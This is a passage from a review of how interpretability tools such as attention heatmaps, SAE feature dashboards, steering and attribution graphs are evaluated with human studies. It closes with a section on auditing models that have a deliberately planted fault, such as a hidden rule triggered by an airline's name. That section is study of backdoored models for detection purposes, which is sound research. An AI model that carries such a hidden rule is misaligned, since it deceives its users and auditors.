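A similar problem affects the helpfulness ratings, although there are far more of them. A thousand articles sounds like a large sample, but one expert's 200 answers resemble each other. Statisticians correct for this with

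effective sample = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where n is the total number of answers, m is the number per person, and ρ is the share of the variation that comes from differences between people. If ρ is 0.2, which is only a guess, 1,000 answers from five people tell us about as much about experts in general as 25 answers from 25 people. Comparisons between encodings suffer less if every expert used all of them, because a harsh rater is harsh about each one. But one expert with a strong dislike of bars could still move the averages noticeably.

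The paper reports no accuracy figures for the four conditions, so readers can't calculate how much the marks affected accuracy. In a second phase, the experts could choose their favourite encoding or turn the marks off. The paper doesn't report their choices either, although a doctor's decision to turn the marks off would show their opinion more clearly than a rating of 2.

### Accuracy with and without the marks

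Kim and Yacef did measure accuracy. They asked students to read three turns of a conversation and guess whether the last speaker was happy, sad, angry or neutral. One version of the transcript described tone and body language in words. Another added a model's attention weights, printing words larger and darker the more weight they had. The analysis covered 104 students, half of them in linguistics.

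The students guessed correctly 65.7 per cent of the time with the attention marks and 67.3 per cent without them, so

measured helpfulness = 65.7 − 67.3 = −1.6 percentage points

The difference is too small to be good evidence that the marks did harm, but it gives no sign that they helped. The students also found the marked version less usable. Some thought the larger words had been spoken more loudly, which is a reasonable mistake in a transcript of speech. Marking the words with a coloured background might have avoided it.

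The result is only partly relevant to language models today. The attention weights came from a hierarchical attention network, an older design with one layer of attention over words and another over turns. Its weights are simpler to draw than a transformer's, so the students had a relatively easy heatmap to read. They were also guessing the speaker's emotion, not the model's answer. Attention could in principle teach people something about a model without making them better at judging emotions.

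A limited search found no study from 2024 to 2026 that compares people's decisions or predictions with and without a transformer's attention heatmaps. The nearest studies highlight words by other methods. *On Evaluating Explanation Utility for Human-AI Decision Making in NLP* (2024) gave people confidentiality agreements with passages highlighted using Input×Gradient, which estimates how much each word affects the output. *Evaluating Saliency Explanations in NLP by Crowdsourcing* (2024) had crowdworkers evaluate several such methods on BERT classifiers for film reviews and news. In *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021), Arora, Pruthi and colleagues asked people to edit hotel reviews to make a BERT classifier less confident in its predictions. People who had trained with popular kinds of highlighting did no better than people who had trained without any.

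Some researchers instead compare attention with words that people have marked. *Calibrating Transformer Attention via Task-Space Sensitivity Feedback* (2025) does this to evaluate a method for adjusting a transformer's attention. One of its scores is the overlap between the two sets of words:

overlap = words in both sets / words in either set

If a model's most attended words are "31", "points", "with" and "the", and a person marks "31", "points" and "rebounds", they share two of the five distinct words, an overlap of 2/5. In one example from a news classifier, the unadjusted attention fell largely on function words, while the adjusted attention was closer to what people would expect. If XLNet's attention also favoured function words, that would help explain why the medical experts found it so unhelpful.

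But a high overlap only means that a heatmap looks reasonable to people. The model whose heatmap hid its use of gender would probably score well on this test, since its attention was on words like "medicine" and not on "Ms.", which few people would mark as a good reason to call someone a physician. Making attention look more sensible could even make a model's bias harder to detect.

A direct experiment would not be difficult to run. Doctors could classify the same kind of articles with plain text, with attention marks, and with the same number of words marked at random, and researchers could compare their accuracy. But a model that is right 97 per cent of the time makes about six mistakes in 200 articles, so a doctor in a study like the one on Epistemonikos would rarely see a wrong prediction. To test whether the marks help doctors notice wrong predictions, researchers would have to include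 many more articles that the model gets wrong.

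## Predicting what the model will output

An editor who uses the news sorter mainly wants to know where it will put each article, and she may be unable to predict that even if she knows exactly when one feature fires.

### Forward and counterfactual simulation

Before a forward simulation test, participants study some of the model's inputs and outputs, with or without a view of what happened inside the model. In the test, they predict the model's outputs for new inputs. The forward gain measures how much the view helps them do this.

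Counterfactual simulation starts from an input whose output the participant already knows. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) sets out the test in two phases. Let x be the original input, y the model's answer to it, x′ the edited input and e the explanation. The predictor P, a person or another model, guesses the answer to x′ twice:

phase 1: guess = P(x, y, x′)

phase 2: guess = P(x, y, e, x′)

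counterfactual gain = accuracy in phase 2 − accuracy in phase 1

For example, the news sorter files "finished with 31 points and 12 rebounds" under Sport. The researcher changes "points" to "per cent" and asks whether the sorter will still choose Sport.

The first phase is necessary because edits often make no difference. If 80 of 100 edits leave the sorter's answer unchanged, a participant who always says "no change" scores 80 per cent without knowing anything about the sorter.

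Both tests are about the model's answer, which may differ from the correct one. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025) gives the example of a model that says dolphins swim because "all aquatic animals swim". A reader would expect the model to say that starfish swim too. If the model says they don't, its explanation has misled the reader, even though its answer about starfish is correct.

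Predictions about free text are harder to test than predictions about a choice between labels. Suppose a model's explanation is that a summary should include the key event. Given an article about the opening ceremony of the Paris Olympics, a reader can infer that the summary will mention the ceremony, but can't predict the summary's exact wording. Researchers therefore have to ask about a property of the text, and they can easily choose one that people would guess without any explanation.

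### A correct label and a wrong prediction

Suppose the news sorter has two labels, Sport and Business. In its last step it multiplies each feature's activation by a weight and adds up the results. A positive total means Sport and a negative one means Business. A football club publishes an annual report that opens with the season's goals and points, and the sorter computes these invented numbers:

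| Feature | Activation | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sports statistics | 6.0 | +0.5 | +3.0 |
| Company results | 4.0 | −0.6 | −2.4 |
| Share prices | 3.0 | −0.5 | −1.5 |
| Amounts of money | 2.0 | −0.3 | −0.6 |
| Total | | | −1.5 |

The viewer has labelled the first feature, sports statistics, correctly. She sees that it is strongly active and knows that it favours Sport, so she predicts Sport. From that feature alone, the probability of Sport would be 1/(1 + e⁻³), or 95 per cent. With all four features, it is 1/(1 + e^1.5), or 18 per cent, and the sorter files the report under Business. No single feature contributes more than sports statistics, but the other three together outweigh it.

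Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021), in *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, found something similar in a BERT model that classifies film reviews as positive or negative. They compared its ordinary last layer, which gives some weight to every number in BERT's final vector, with a sparse one that uses only a few of them. They restricted each layer to either its five most heavily weighted features or all the others.

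| Features used | Accuracy, ordinary layer | Accuracy, sparse layer |
|---|---|---|
| All | 91.5% | 90.4% |
| The five with the largest weights | 53.1% | 90.4% |
| All except those five | 91.3% | 50.9% |

In the ordinary layer, the top five features are almost useless on their own, and the model barely depends on them. A viewer could know all five exactly, add up their contributions and still predict the model's answer little better than by guessing. The five features alone get 53.1 per cent of reviews right and the full model gets 8.5 per cent wrong, so the two can agree on at most about 62 per cent of reviews. A dashboard that lists a model's "top features" can therefore describe each one accurately and still give a poor idea of the model's answer.

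### Choosing the image the model prefers

Wong and colleagues made their sparse layers by keeping the rest of the network and refitting the last step with a penalty on its weights, w:

penalty = λ · [α · Σ|w| + (1 − α) · ½Σw²]

λ sets the strength of the penalty and α the balance between its two terms. The first term pushes many weights to exactly zero. For ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, a network could recognise each class from about 20 features instead of 2,048, at a small cost in accuracy.

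They then tested whether people could predict the decisions of an image model with each kind of layer. Workers on Mechanical Turk saw five features that the layer uses to recognise a class, along with their weights, but not the class's name. They then chose which of three photographs best matched the hidden class. The correct answer was the photograph to which the model gave the highest probability for that class.

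Workers chose correctly 63.0 per cent of the time (±3.0 points) with the sparse layer and 35.6 per cent (±3.1) with the ordinary, dense layer. Guessing would give 33.3 per cent, which is a fair baseline because the features were the only clue to the class. The gains over guessing are therefore about 30 points and 2 points. The results were similar whether or not the model's preferred photograph belonged to the class, so workers weren't succeeding just by spotting the right object.

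The dense layer's features may have produced almost no gain because they were harder to read, or workers may have read them correctly but predicted wrongly because hundreds of other features also affected the decision. The study doesn't show which explanation is right. The sparse layer also makes some decisions differently, so the study compares two models rather than two views of one model. Someone who wants to understand a model already in use would need to check how often the sparse version agrees with it.

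This human test used only an image model. Wong and colleagues displayed the BERT model's features as word clouds but did not ask anyone to make predictions from them. The clouds suggest why a dense layer might confuse readers, since the second most prominent feature for positive reviews responded to negative words.

A program, not a person, used the word clouds to edit reviews. It replaced a positive word with a negative one from the same feature's cloud, such as "likable" with "irritating". These swaps reversed the model's prediction 73.1 per cent of the time with the sparse layer and 52.2 per cent with the dense one. But even without seeing any features, most people would expect such a swap to make a review more negative, so the result is weak evidence of what readers would gain from the clouds.

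### Editing reviews to change a prediction

Arora and colleagues chose a task where common sense helps little. Their BERT classifier labels hotel reviews as genuine or fake and is right 89.8 per cent of the time, whereas people are right about 60 per cent of the time. Participants therefore couldn't predict the classifier's answers just by deciding for themselves whether a review was fake.

The study had 173 participants, about 25 in each group. For each review, they guessed the classifier's answer, then had up to three minutes to edit the review to make the classifier less confident, without changing what the review said about the stay. For example, they could change "My husband and I" to "We" but couldn't invent an unfriendly waiter. After every edit, they saw the new prediction and its confidence. Each person worked through 20 training reviews, with explanations for most groups, and 10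 test reviews without explanations. A test review followed every two training reviews, because participants in the earlier study by Hase and Bansal had struggled to remember what they had learned.

Two groups saw highlights from popular methods, LIME and integrated gradients. LIME fits a simple model to the classifier's behaviour on altered copies of one text, while integrated gradients adds up each word's effect as the input changes from a neutral reference to the real text. For two other groups, Arora and colleagues trained a linear model, which gives each word a fixed weight, to imitate BERT. Both groups saw highlights based on those weights, and one also saw the 20 words most strongly associated with each label. The table gives the results for BERT. The column for guesses covers all 30 reviews, because participants always guessed before seeing an explanation. The other columns cover the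 test reviews.

| Explanation during training | Correct guesses | Average fall in confidence | Predictions reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.1% | 9.2 points | 12.4% |
| LIME | 56.4% | 6.1 points | 7.7% |
| Integrated gradients | 56.6% | 10.4 points | 13.6% |
| Weights from the linear model | 60.5% | 14.9 points | 21.3% |
| The same weights and the word list | 55.7% | 23.6 points | 31.6% |

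Only the group with the word list did significantly better on the test reviews than the group without explanations. After adjusting for differences between sets of reviews, Arora and colleagues estimate that this group lowered the classifier's confidence by an extra 14.3 points (95 per cent interval 8.7 to 19.9) and reversed an extra 18.7 per cent of predictions (10.8 to 26.6). The linear weights alone may have helped, but the evidence for this is weaker.

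No explanation significantly improved people's guesses, and the group that was best at changing the classifier's answers was the least accurate at guessing them. This can happen because a participant editing a review only needs to know a few words that push the classifier one way or the other, and the screen shows whether each edit has worked. To guess the classifier's answer, the participant has to weigh everything in the review at once. Similarly, the viewer of the football club's report could make it look more like sport by adding match statistics, without knowing which label it started with.

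These explanations were word-level attributions, not views of features inside BERT, so they are only indirect evidence about neurons or SAE features. The word list may have helped more than the highlights because, like a feature page, it describes the model's behaviour across many texts. Highlights describe one text at a time, so readers have to find the common patterns themselves. The list also helped because simple word weights describe this classifier well. The linear model gave the same answer as BERT on 88.2 per cent of new reviews, but a list of 40 words is unlikely to do as well for a chatbot.

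### Promoted tokens and steering

Of the ways to show a feature, a list of the tokens it promotes is the most directly about output. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues) gives an example of why a viewer might need this list. One feature activates mostly on sentences about business and competition but promotes the idea of war, a connection found in phrases like "trade war" and "bidding war". A viewer who saw only the activating sentences could label them correctly and still not expect the model to write "war".

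Descriptions of a feature based on the texts that activate it often differ from descriptions based on the tokens it promotes. Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared the two for 100 SAE features, using only descriptions that had passed their automated tests. The descriptions matched for 41 per cent of the features. For 23 per cent they covered different aspects that fitted together, for another 23 per cent the token-based description gave a broader version of the same theme, and for 13 per cent the two had no clear relation.

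Steering tests a feature's effect directly by changing the model while it runs. One way is to add a multiple of the feature's direction, d, to the vector at each token, r:

r ← r + α · d

Here α sets the strength of the push. Gur-Arieh and colleagues instead held the feature's activation at a high value while the model continued openings such as "I think". They tested a description like this:

1. Steer with the feature, using three openings and four strengths, to get 12 short texts.
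2. Do the same with two other features chosen at random.
3. Show a judge the description and the three sets of texts.
4. Ask which set the described feature produced. A guess is right one time in three.

The judge was a language model, GPT-4o mini. For SAE features from one part of Gemma 2 2B, it chose correctly 49 per cent of the time with descriptions based on activating texts, 56 per cent with promoted tokens, and 55 per cent with the tokens whose scores rose most under steering. Descriptions that combined views generally did better still. But promoted tokens had little or no advantage for comparable features in GPT-2, where all three kinds of description scored between 43 and 44 per cent.

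The study also included a smaller human evaluation, in which three graduate students did the same matching task for 100 features and six rated how well descriptions captured what activates a feature and what it does to the output. The ratings mostly followed the automated results, although promoted tokens were rated slightly lower on output than expected. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suspect this is because people find it hard to notice small changes across many texts. In support, they report that the judge outperformed the students on the matching task. But the test they used allows the judge a margin of 0.15, so passing it shows only that the judge was not much worse than a person.

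Matching is also easier than predicting, because participants can already see the steered texts. When the researchers turned up a feature for crises, the model wrote that something "has now become an epidemic!" and then produced a complaint about flies in restaurants. Most people could match that text to its label, but few would have predicted the complaint about flies. No participant had to predict what a steered model would write before seeing the text.

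Steering also avoids the problem with the football club's report, because holding one feature at an unusually high value makes it much more likely to outweigh the others than it is in ordinary use. A person who could predict steered text perfectly would know which way the feature pushes the model, but not how often it outweighs the other features when the model runs normally.

Several other studies have used automated measures to examine how what activates a feature differs from the feature's effect on the model's output. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) gives each feature two scores. The input score measures how well the tokens the feature promotes match the text that activates it, and the output score measures how well they match what the model writes when steered with the feature. Features with high output scores were much better for steering, while those with high input scores were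 relatively ineffective, even when they seemed relevant to the target concept.

*Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?* compares automated interpretability with steering success across 90 SAEs and finds a Kendall correlation of about 0.30. If there are no ties, the more interpretable SAE is also better for steering in about 65 per cent of pairs, compared with 50 per cent if the two measures were unrelated. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) again used a language model, GPT-5.1, to judge whether steering had worked.

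### People and recent chat models

The closest recent human experiments use directions that stand for personality traits. *Neural Transparency* (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2025) asked 80 people to write a system prompt (a chatbot's standing instructions) for an emotional-support companion based on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, and to predict how strongly it would show traits such as empathy and sycophancy. Compared with scores from the model's activations, participants misjudged 11 of the 15 traits the researchers could analyse. Some participants saw a circular chart of the scores, but only after making their predictions, so the study can't show whether the chart would have improved the predictions. The activation scores were also poor for some traits, especially hallucination.

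A larger experiment tested such a chart properly. Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration*, studied 246 people using Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. To find the direction for a trait, they averaged the model's activations over responses that showed the trait and subtracted the average over responses that showed its opposite. The trait's score at any point in a conversation is

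s = (a · v) / ‖v‖²

where a is the model's vector at the last token of the user's message and v is the trait's direction. Participants rated six traits after reading the system prompt, chatted for ten minutes, and rated the traits again. In the second of two sessions, one group saw a fixed chart of the scores, another saw a chart that changed during the conversation, and a control group saw only definitions of the traits.

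People with a chart gave ratings closer to the scores than people without one, by 0.36 standard deviations. If the errors follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person with a chart would be more accurate than a randomly chosen person without one about 60 per cent of the time. The changing chart worked better than the fixed one.

However, the "correct" ratings came from the same scores that the chart displayed. Before the conversation, participants could do well by copying the chart onto the rating scale, and Karny and colleagues describe that rating as mainly a check that people understood the chart. The ratings after the conversation are a better test of understanding, but they were not predictions, because participants had by then seen how the chatbot behaved.

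The scores rose steadily with the level of a trait requested in the system prompt, which is some evidence that they reflect behaviour. But in simulated conversations with the ordinary assistant, messages written to provoke sycophancy raised the sycophancy score by only 0.06, compared with 0.66 for empathy. The chatbot may not have become more sycophantic, or the score may have failed to reflect the change. In the second case, a participant who judged the replies correctly would have lost marks.

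Researchers chose these traits in advance, whereas people who use SAE features usually have to work out what each one represents. A limited search found no experiments from 2025 or 2026 in which people predict a current model's outputs from SAE features. In Kerrigan and colleagues' study of the SAEfarer dashboard, participants spent 30 minutes relating features to a news classifier's predictions and errors, but they explored freely and took no scored prediction test.

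The same search found no such experiment for attribution graphs, which are diagrams of the features that contributed to one output and how they affected each other. Researchers are automating the work of interpreting these graphs too. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *ADAG* that earlier work relied on people interpreting each feature ad hoc, and they use language models to write and score the explanations instead. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) had a language model sort features into groups, which is slow to do by hand, and found its groups as interpretable as those made by people. They measured this with automated scores, so it is unknown whether either kind of group helps a reader predict what the model will output.

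Simulatability tests now also use language models in place of people. In *ConSim* (2025), a language model studies a classifier's predictions, with or without concepts from SAEs and other methods, and then predicts the classifier's answers on new texts. The runs without concepts provide an important baseline. But *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) argues that such simulators can bypass the explanations, in which case their results are little evidence of how useful the explanations are to a reader.

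Whether an explanation seems to help or harm can depend on the simulator. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) used five simulators, from the small Gemma-3-12B to Claude Opus 4.8, to test models' written explanations of their own behaviour. The original models' explanations did not improve the simulators' predictions. After training meant to improve them, the explanations helped the weaker simulators but made the stronger ones less accurate, because the explanations contained confident claims that were often wrong. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), both people and language models predicted a model's behaviour before and after reading its explanations. The same design would work for a page of SAE features.

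## Using feature views to debug, explore and audit models

Guessing a model's outputs is rarely anyone's job. An editor whose news sorter files earnings reports under Sport wants to find the cause and fix it, and she can try several things besides looking at features. She can read the misfiled articles, search the training data or feed the sorter altered articles. A view is useful to her in practice if she does the job better with it than with the best of these alternatives in the same amount of time:

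practical usefulness = performance with the view − performance with the best alternative

Measured helpfulness, by contrast, is performance with the view minus performance without it. Suppose editors are looking for ten known faults in a model that sorts articles. In an afternoon, they find six with a feature dashboard, three with only the model's outputs, and seven with a keyword search through the misfiled articles. The dashboard's measured helpfulness is three faults, but its practical usefulness is minus one, because the keyword search finds one more.

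A person can predict a model well and still be unable to repair it. An editor who has noticed that the sorter files anything containing "quarter" under Sport can predict many of its mistakes. She still doesn't know whether someone mislabelled a batch of training articles or the training data contained too few earnings reports, and these faults need different repairs. Conversely, in the hotel-review experiment, the group that was best at changing the classifier's answers was the worst at predicting them. An editor who sees that a feature fires on reporters' names can also sensibly switch it off without knowing where the sorter will put any particular article.

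### Switching off features that look irrelevant

*FIND* (Lertvittayakumjorn, Specia and Toni, 2020) tested this kind of repair on convolutional network classifiers, which are older and much smaller than today's language models. Each classifier had 30 features, each of which responded to patterns of two, three or four consecutive words. The view of each feature was a word cloud of the training phrases that had activated it, with larger type for stronger activations.

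Workers on Mechanical Turk looked at each cloud and said which class it was relevant to, if any. If most of the ten workers chose a different class from the one the feature supported, or no class, the researchers switched the feature off. The classifier then computed its class probabilities as

p = softmax((W ⊙ Q)f + b)

Here f holds the 30 feature values, W holds their weights for each class, and b holds a constant for each class. Q starts as a grid of ones with the same shape as W, and ⊙ multiplies Q and W entry by entry. Setting a feature's column in Q to zero removes that feature from every class's total. The researchers then refitted the remaining weights on the original training data. They repeated this with three separately trained networks per task and averaged the results.

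A preliminary experiment tested whether workers could tell good features from bad ones. The classifiers were trained on only 500 restaurant reviews or 100 product reviews, so some features reflected chance patterns in the training data. The researchers ranked the 30 features by the workers' answers and removed ten at a time. The scores are macro F1, the average of the F1 scores across classes.

| Features removed | Restaurant reviews | Product reviews |
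|---|---|---|
| None | 0.732 | 0.829 |
| The ten ranked highest | 0.676 | 0.744 |
| The middle ten | 0.710 | 0.785 |
| The ten ranked lowest | 0.743 | 0.821 |

Removing ten features at random would probably give scores close to the average of the last three rows, about 0.71 and 0.78, so the workers' choices were three or four points better than chance. The small rise from 0.732 to 0.743 is much less certain, because the three networks' scores had a standard deviation of about 0.04.

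The same procedure failed on BiLSTMs, which read a text word by word. On restaurant reviews, removing the ten highest-ranked features lowered macro F1 by only 0.001, while removing the middle ten lowered it by 0.014. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues suspect that their word clouds, which they had to build differently for these networks, did not represent the features accurately. Inaccurate word clouds would make it harder for people to judge which features are relevant.

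The main experiments used classifiers with more realistic faults. One distinguished surgeons from nurses by their biographies, in data where gender was a strong clue. Another detected abusive posts and tended to classify harmless texts about women as abusive. The researchers measured bias by comparing error rates for texts that mention men and texts that mention women:

false positive gap = |FPR − FPR(men)| + |FPR − FPR(women)|

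For the biographies, FPR is the share of surgeons whom the classifier calls nurses. If it makes this mistake for 5 per cent of surgeons overall, including 1 per cent of the men and 21 per cent of the women, the gap is 0.04 + 0.16 = 0.20. The false negative gap is calculated the same way, using the share of nurses whom the classifier calls surgeons.

| | Biographies: false positive gap | Biographies: false negative gap | Abuse: false positive gap | Abuse: false negative gap |
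|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 0.250 | 0.338 | 0.232 | 0.212 |
| After the workers' choices | 0.163 | 0.149 | 0.303 | 0.220 |
| After one annotator's stricter choices | 0.118 | 0.085 | 0.205 | 0.184 |

For the biographies, the workers' votes removed about 11 of the 30 features. The false negative gap fell by more than half, while macro F1 fell only from 0.950 to 0.934. For abusive posts, their votes removed 12 features and the bias got worse. The workers had instructions to ignore gender when choosing a class, but many features combined gender with signs of abuse, as in "these girls are terrible". The workers correctly marked these features as relevant, so they were kept. The classifier may then have relied on them more, because fewer other features were left.

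One annotator then went through the word clouds again and removed every feature whose prominent phrases contained a gendered word. This reduced both kinds of bias in both tasks, although macro F1 for abusive posts fell from 0.783 to 0.743. The rule worked better than the crowd's judgement, but applying it hardly requires a person, because a program could have found the same features using the list of gendered words that the researchers had already compiled to measure the bias. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues also mention an established alternative for faults that people anticipate, adding copies of the training texts with the genders swapped, but they did not compare their method with it.

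Feature views are more useful when nobody knows what is wrong with the model. The best evidence is from a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism". Its word clouds for atheism included the names of frequent posters, such as Keith and Schneider, which don't help classify other texts. Workers voted to remove about 14 features.

| Training texts | Test texts | Macro F1 before | Macro F1 after |
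|---|---|---|---|
| Newsgroup posts on religion | Other posts from the same newsgroups | 0.853 | 0.828 |
| Newsgroup posts on religion | Web pages on religion | 0.731 | 0.799 |
| Reviews of clothing | Other reviews of clothing | 0.862 | 0.856 |
| Reviews of clothing | Reviews of music | 0.695 | 0.701 |

On web pages, the classifier improved by almost seven points, a large gain for a few hundred quick judgements. The clothing classifier had no such obvious fault, but the workers removed six of its features, including one for phrases like "my 3 year old", which often appear in positive reviews of children's clothes. The gain on music reviews was tiny, probably because most of the features were already sensible.

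The study compared the repaired classifiers only with the originals, so these gains show that the word clouds helped, but not that they are useful in practice. A developer with a few dozen labelled web pages could have removed each feature in turn and kept the changes that improved the score, without any word clouds. But the developer would have needed to know in advance that the classifier would be used on web pages, while the Mechanical Turk workers needed only the word clouds and the class names.

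This method is also hard to apply to larger models. With ten answers per feature, a classifier with 30 features needs 300 answers. The 768 numbers in BERT's final vector would need 7,680, and the 6,144 features in the SAE for the news classifier would need 61,440. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues suggest switching off whole attention heads in BERT instead. Their 30 features also fed directly into the classifier's prediction, whereas many SAE features come from the middle of a model and affect its output through later layers.

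### Exploring a model with an SAE dashboard

Nobody can look at thousands of features one by one, so a dashboard has to help its user choose which to inspect. SAEfarer, a tool by Kerrigan and colleagues, does this by ranking features by the classifier's mistakes. For each feature, the tool collects the articles in which the feature fires on at least one token and counts how the classifier labelled them. A user who wants to know why the classifier puts technology stories under Business can list the features whose articles most often show that error.

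A ranking like this will also place some features near the top by chance. Suppose the classifier gets 10 per cent of articles wrong and 1,000 rare features each fire in just ten articles. Even if none of these features is related to the errors, about 13 of them will have at least four errors among their ten articles. SAEfarer shows how often each feature fires, so a careful user can discount the rare ones, but someone who has just spotted a plausible theme may not think to check. Kerrigan and colleagues also point out that the ranking treats faint and strong activations alike, and that a feature that accompanies an error need not cause it.

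The five doctoral students who tried SAEfarer already knew about SAEs. Their two-hour video calls included a tutorial and practice questions, followed by 30 minutes of free exploration. On a standard usability questionnaire, they rated the tool 79 out of 100 on average, which corresponds to "good". But the researchers did not give them a particular fault to find or score what they found, so it is impossible to tell whether the students learned more than they would have from half an hour reading the misfiled articles.

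The students' complaints are more informative than their scores. They often wanted to read the whole article, not just a snippet. When a feature had a high error rate, they sometimes thought the classifier's answer looked reasonable, but they couldn't tell whether the classifier or the dataset's label was wrong without the full text, which the low-tech alternative provides. Snippets also made it harder to test ideas, because a snippet copied into the tool's test box could produce different activations without the words around it.

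Some students also doubted the SAE itself, because some features had no clear meaning and others behaved in ways the students could not reproduce with their own sentences. A better layout would do little for such features. One student called SAEfarer "a nice tool" but expected the quality of the SAEs to limit it. Several students wanted to see all the features active on one text. This would at least let a user notice when other features outweigh the one she is studying, as with the football club's annual report.

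*ConceptViz* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool for finding the feature that matches a given concept. The user types a word such as "plant", and the tool compares it with written descriptions of 16,384 SAE features in each of the 26 layers of Gemma 2 2B. It recommends a layer and shows that layer's features on a map, placing those with similar descriptions close together. The user can then test a feature on their own text or steer the model with it.

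The tool also plots example texts by how strongly they activate the feature and how well they match its description. An expert who tried it found a feature described as "references to plants and plant-related topics". One text that used "plant" to mean a factory activated the feature strongly but matched the description poorly. This shows how a view can help people spot a misleading label.

In the user study, 12 computer science students with some knowledge of SAEs had 20 minutes to find the feature most relevant to "negative emotions" and another 20 to explore a concept of their own. They then rated the tool's parts and general usability, with averages between 4.33 and 4.67 out of 5. Li and colleagues report only these ratings and interview comments, though they could easily have used the guided task to measure performance, for example by recording how many students found the same feature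 and how quickly. One student said the tool helped them find the relevant layer quickly, but there are no timings for a plain text search over the same descriptions, so readers can't check how much time the tool saved.

Users of circuit tracing, which produces attribution graphs, have even more to look through. Patel and colleagues had a language model annotate 1,000 graphs for completions of Wikipedia text, then used a language model judge to select the ones worth a person's attention. On questions about capitals that require an intermediate step, the annotations included that step in 97 of 100 cases. This result is encouraging, but the researchers knew what to look for. In open exploration, a person who reads only the selected graphs will miss whatever the judge filtered out.

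### Comparing a tool with an alternative

Some recent studies included a comparison group. In *Neural Transparency*, Karny and colleagues randomly chose which of their 80 participants would see the chart of trait scores. All participants could revise their chatbot's instructions during a ten-minute conversation with it.

The chart did not significantly change how people revised their instructions, although it made them trust the chatbot more. With about 40 people in each group, the study could reliably detect only fairly large differences, of roughly 0.6 standard deviations or more, so a modest effect remains possible. People may also have found it easier to judge the chatbot by talking to it, which would have left the chart with little to add.

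*PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) used a stronger comparison, Transformer Explainer, which is a popular interactive guide to how a transformer works. The PatchLens tool lets non-experts apply the logit lens at every layer and copy an activation from one prompt's run into another's by dragging it. With the right activation, a model that was about to place the Colosseum in Rome places it in Paris. The researchers randomly assigned 61 people without a background in AI to one of the two tools. Both groups then answered 13 questions about language models.

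The PatchLens group answered 7.44 questions correctly on average and the other group 8.66, a difference of −1.22 (95 per cent interval −2.78 to 0.34). This interval is consistent with a substantial disadvantage for PatchLens, but with no more than a very small advantage. About a quarter of the difference came from one question whose answers all used the term "weights", which was not covered in the PatchLens tutorial.

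The questions covered general facts, such as that a model writes one token at a time and that a confident answer can be wrong. They did not test whether people could investigate a particular prompt, which is what PatchLens is for. For that, the study measured only activity. With PatchLens, 21 of 32 people wrote at least one prompt from scratch, compared with 1 of 29 with Transformer Explainer. Part of this gap arises because PatchLens shows nothing until the user runs a prompt, while Transformer Explainer opens with an example.

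Writing more prompts does not necessarily lead to better conclusions. Before building the tool, Lincroft and colleagues ran a workshop on the logit lens with 13 philosophy graduate students. One student tested for stereotypes with the prompt "man: woman, king: queen, actor: actress, pilot:" and found that "steward" ranked highly in intermediate layers before the model settled on "co", presumably the start of "copilot". The student was "not sure how I could use this to draw firm conclusions". Testing whether the model held a stereotype would take many similar prompts about other jobs, and the students had trouble designing and running such experiments.

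Comprehension tests have a similar limitation, because even a perfect score would show only that someone can read an analysis, not that they can use it to find a fault. In *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* (2026), 18 computer science undergraduates used three pages of model analyses, including a circuit trace, and answered three multiple-choice questions about each. Students with more experience of language models did not score significantly higher. The correlation was 0.30, but with so few people, only a correlation above about 0.47 would have been significant.

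### Whether readable features are the useful ones

A user who finds a feature with a clear meaning may want to turn it up or down to change what the model writes. The feature is only useful for this if it has the effect its label suggests. *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, the comparison of 90 SAEs, used language models to judge both interpretability and steering.

The steering score combines three marks, each from 0 to 2, for expressing the concept (C), following the instruction (I) and writing fluently (F):

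steering score = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

A feature scores zero overall if it scores zero on any one criterion, for example if it fills the text with its concept but ruins the grammar. Average scores for the three language models in the study were between 0.13 and 0.17, so most features were poor tools for steering, regardless of their labels.

The correlation between interpretability and steering was weak overall (0.30) but varied a lot with sparsity. It was 0.54 among SAEs with about 50 features active per token and −0.22 among those with about 520, although each of these figures comes from only 15 SAEs. A user with a very sparse SAE therefore has somewhat better reason to expect readable features to be effective for steering.

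The researchers then selected the features that most changed the model's probabilities for the next token, which roughly doubled the average steering scores. They report that interpretability no longer correlated with usefulness after this selection (the correlation was −0.07) and conclude that interpretability is at best irrelevant for the most effective features. That conclusion is too strong, because they correlated interpretability with the percentage gain from selection, not with the final steering score. Suppose selection raises one SAE's score from 0.10 to 0.30 and another's from 0.20 to 0.40. The second SAE steers better before and after selection, but it gains 100 per cent while the first gains 200 per cent. If the second is also more interpretable, interpretability correlates with better steering but a smaller gain. The interpretability scores are also for whole SAEs, so they don't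 show whether the selected features were interpretable.

### Auditing for a fault nobody has described

An auditor has a harder job than the workers who looked at word clouds for surgeons and nurses, because she does not know whether the model has a fault or what it might be. Researchers can test audit methods by planting a fault and asking teams to find it. For example, they could train the news sorter to file every article that mentions a certain airline under Business, then give the teams a few days and a set of tools.

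A team with an SAE dashboard may find the planted rule without much help from the dashboard. It might also have the training data, where a search for odd labels could reveal the airline, and it can run the sorter on articles of its own. A feature for airlines might provide the first clue or only confirm what someone had already noticed in the data. Asking the team afterwards which tool helped most gives another rating of how helpful the tools seemed.

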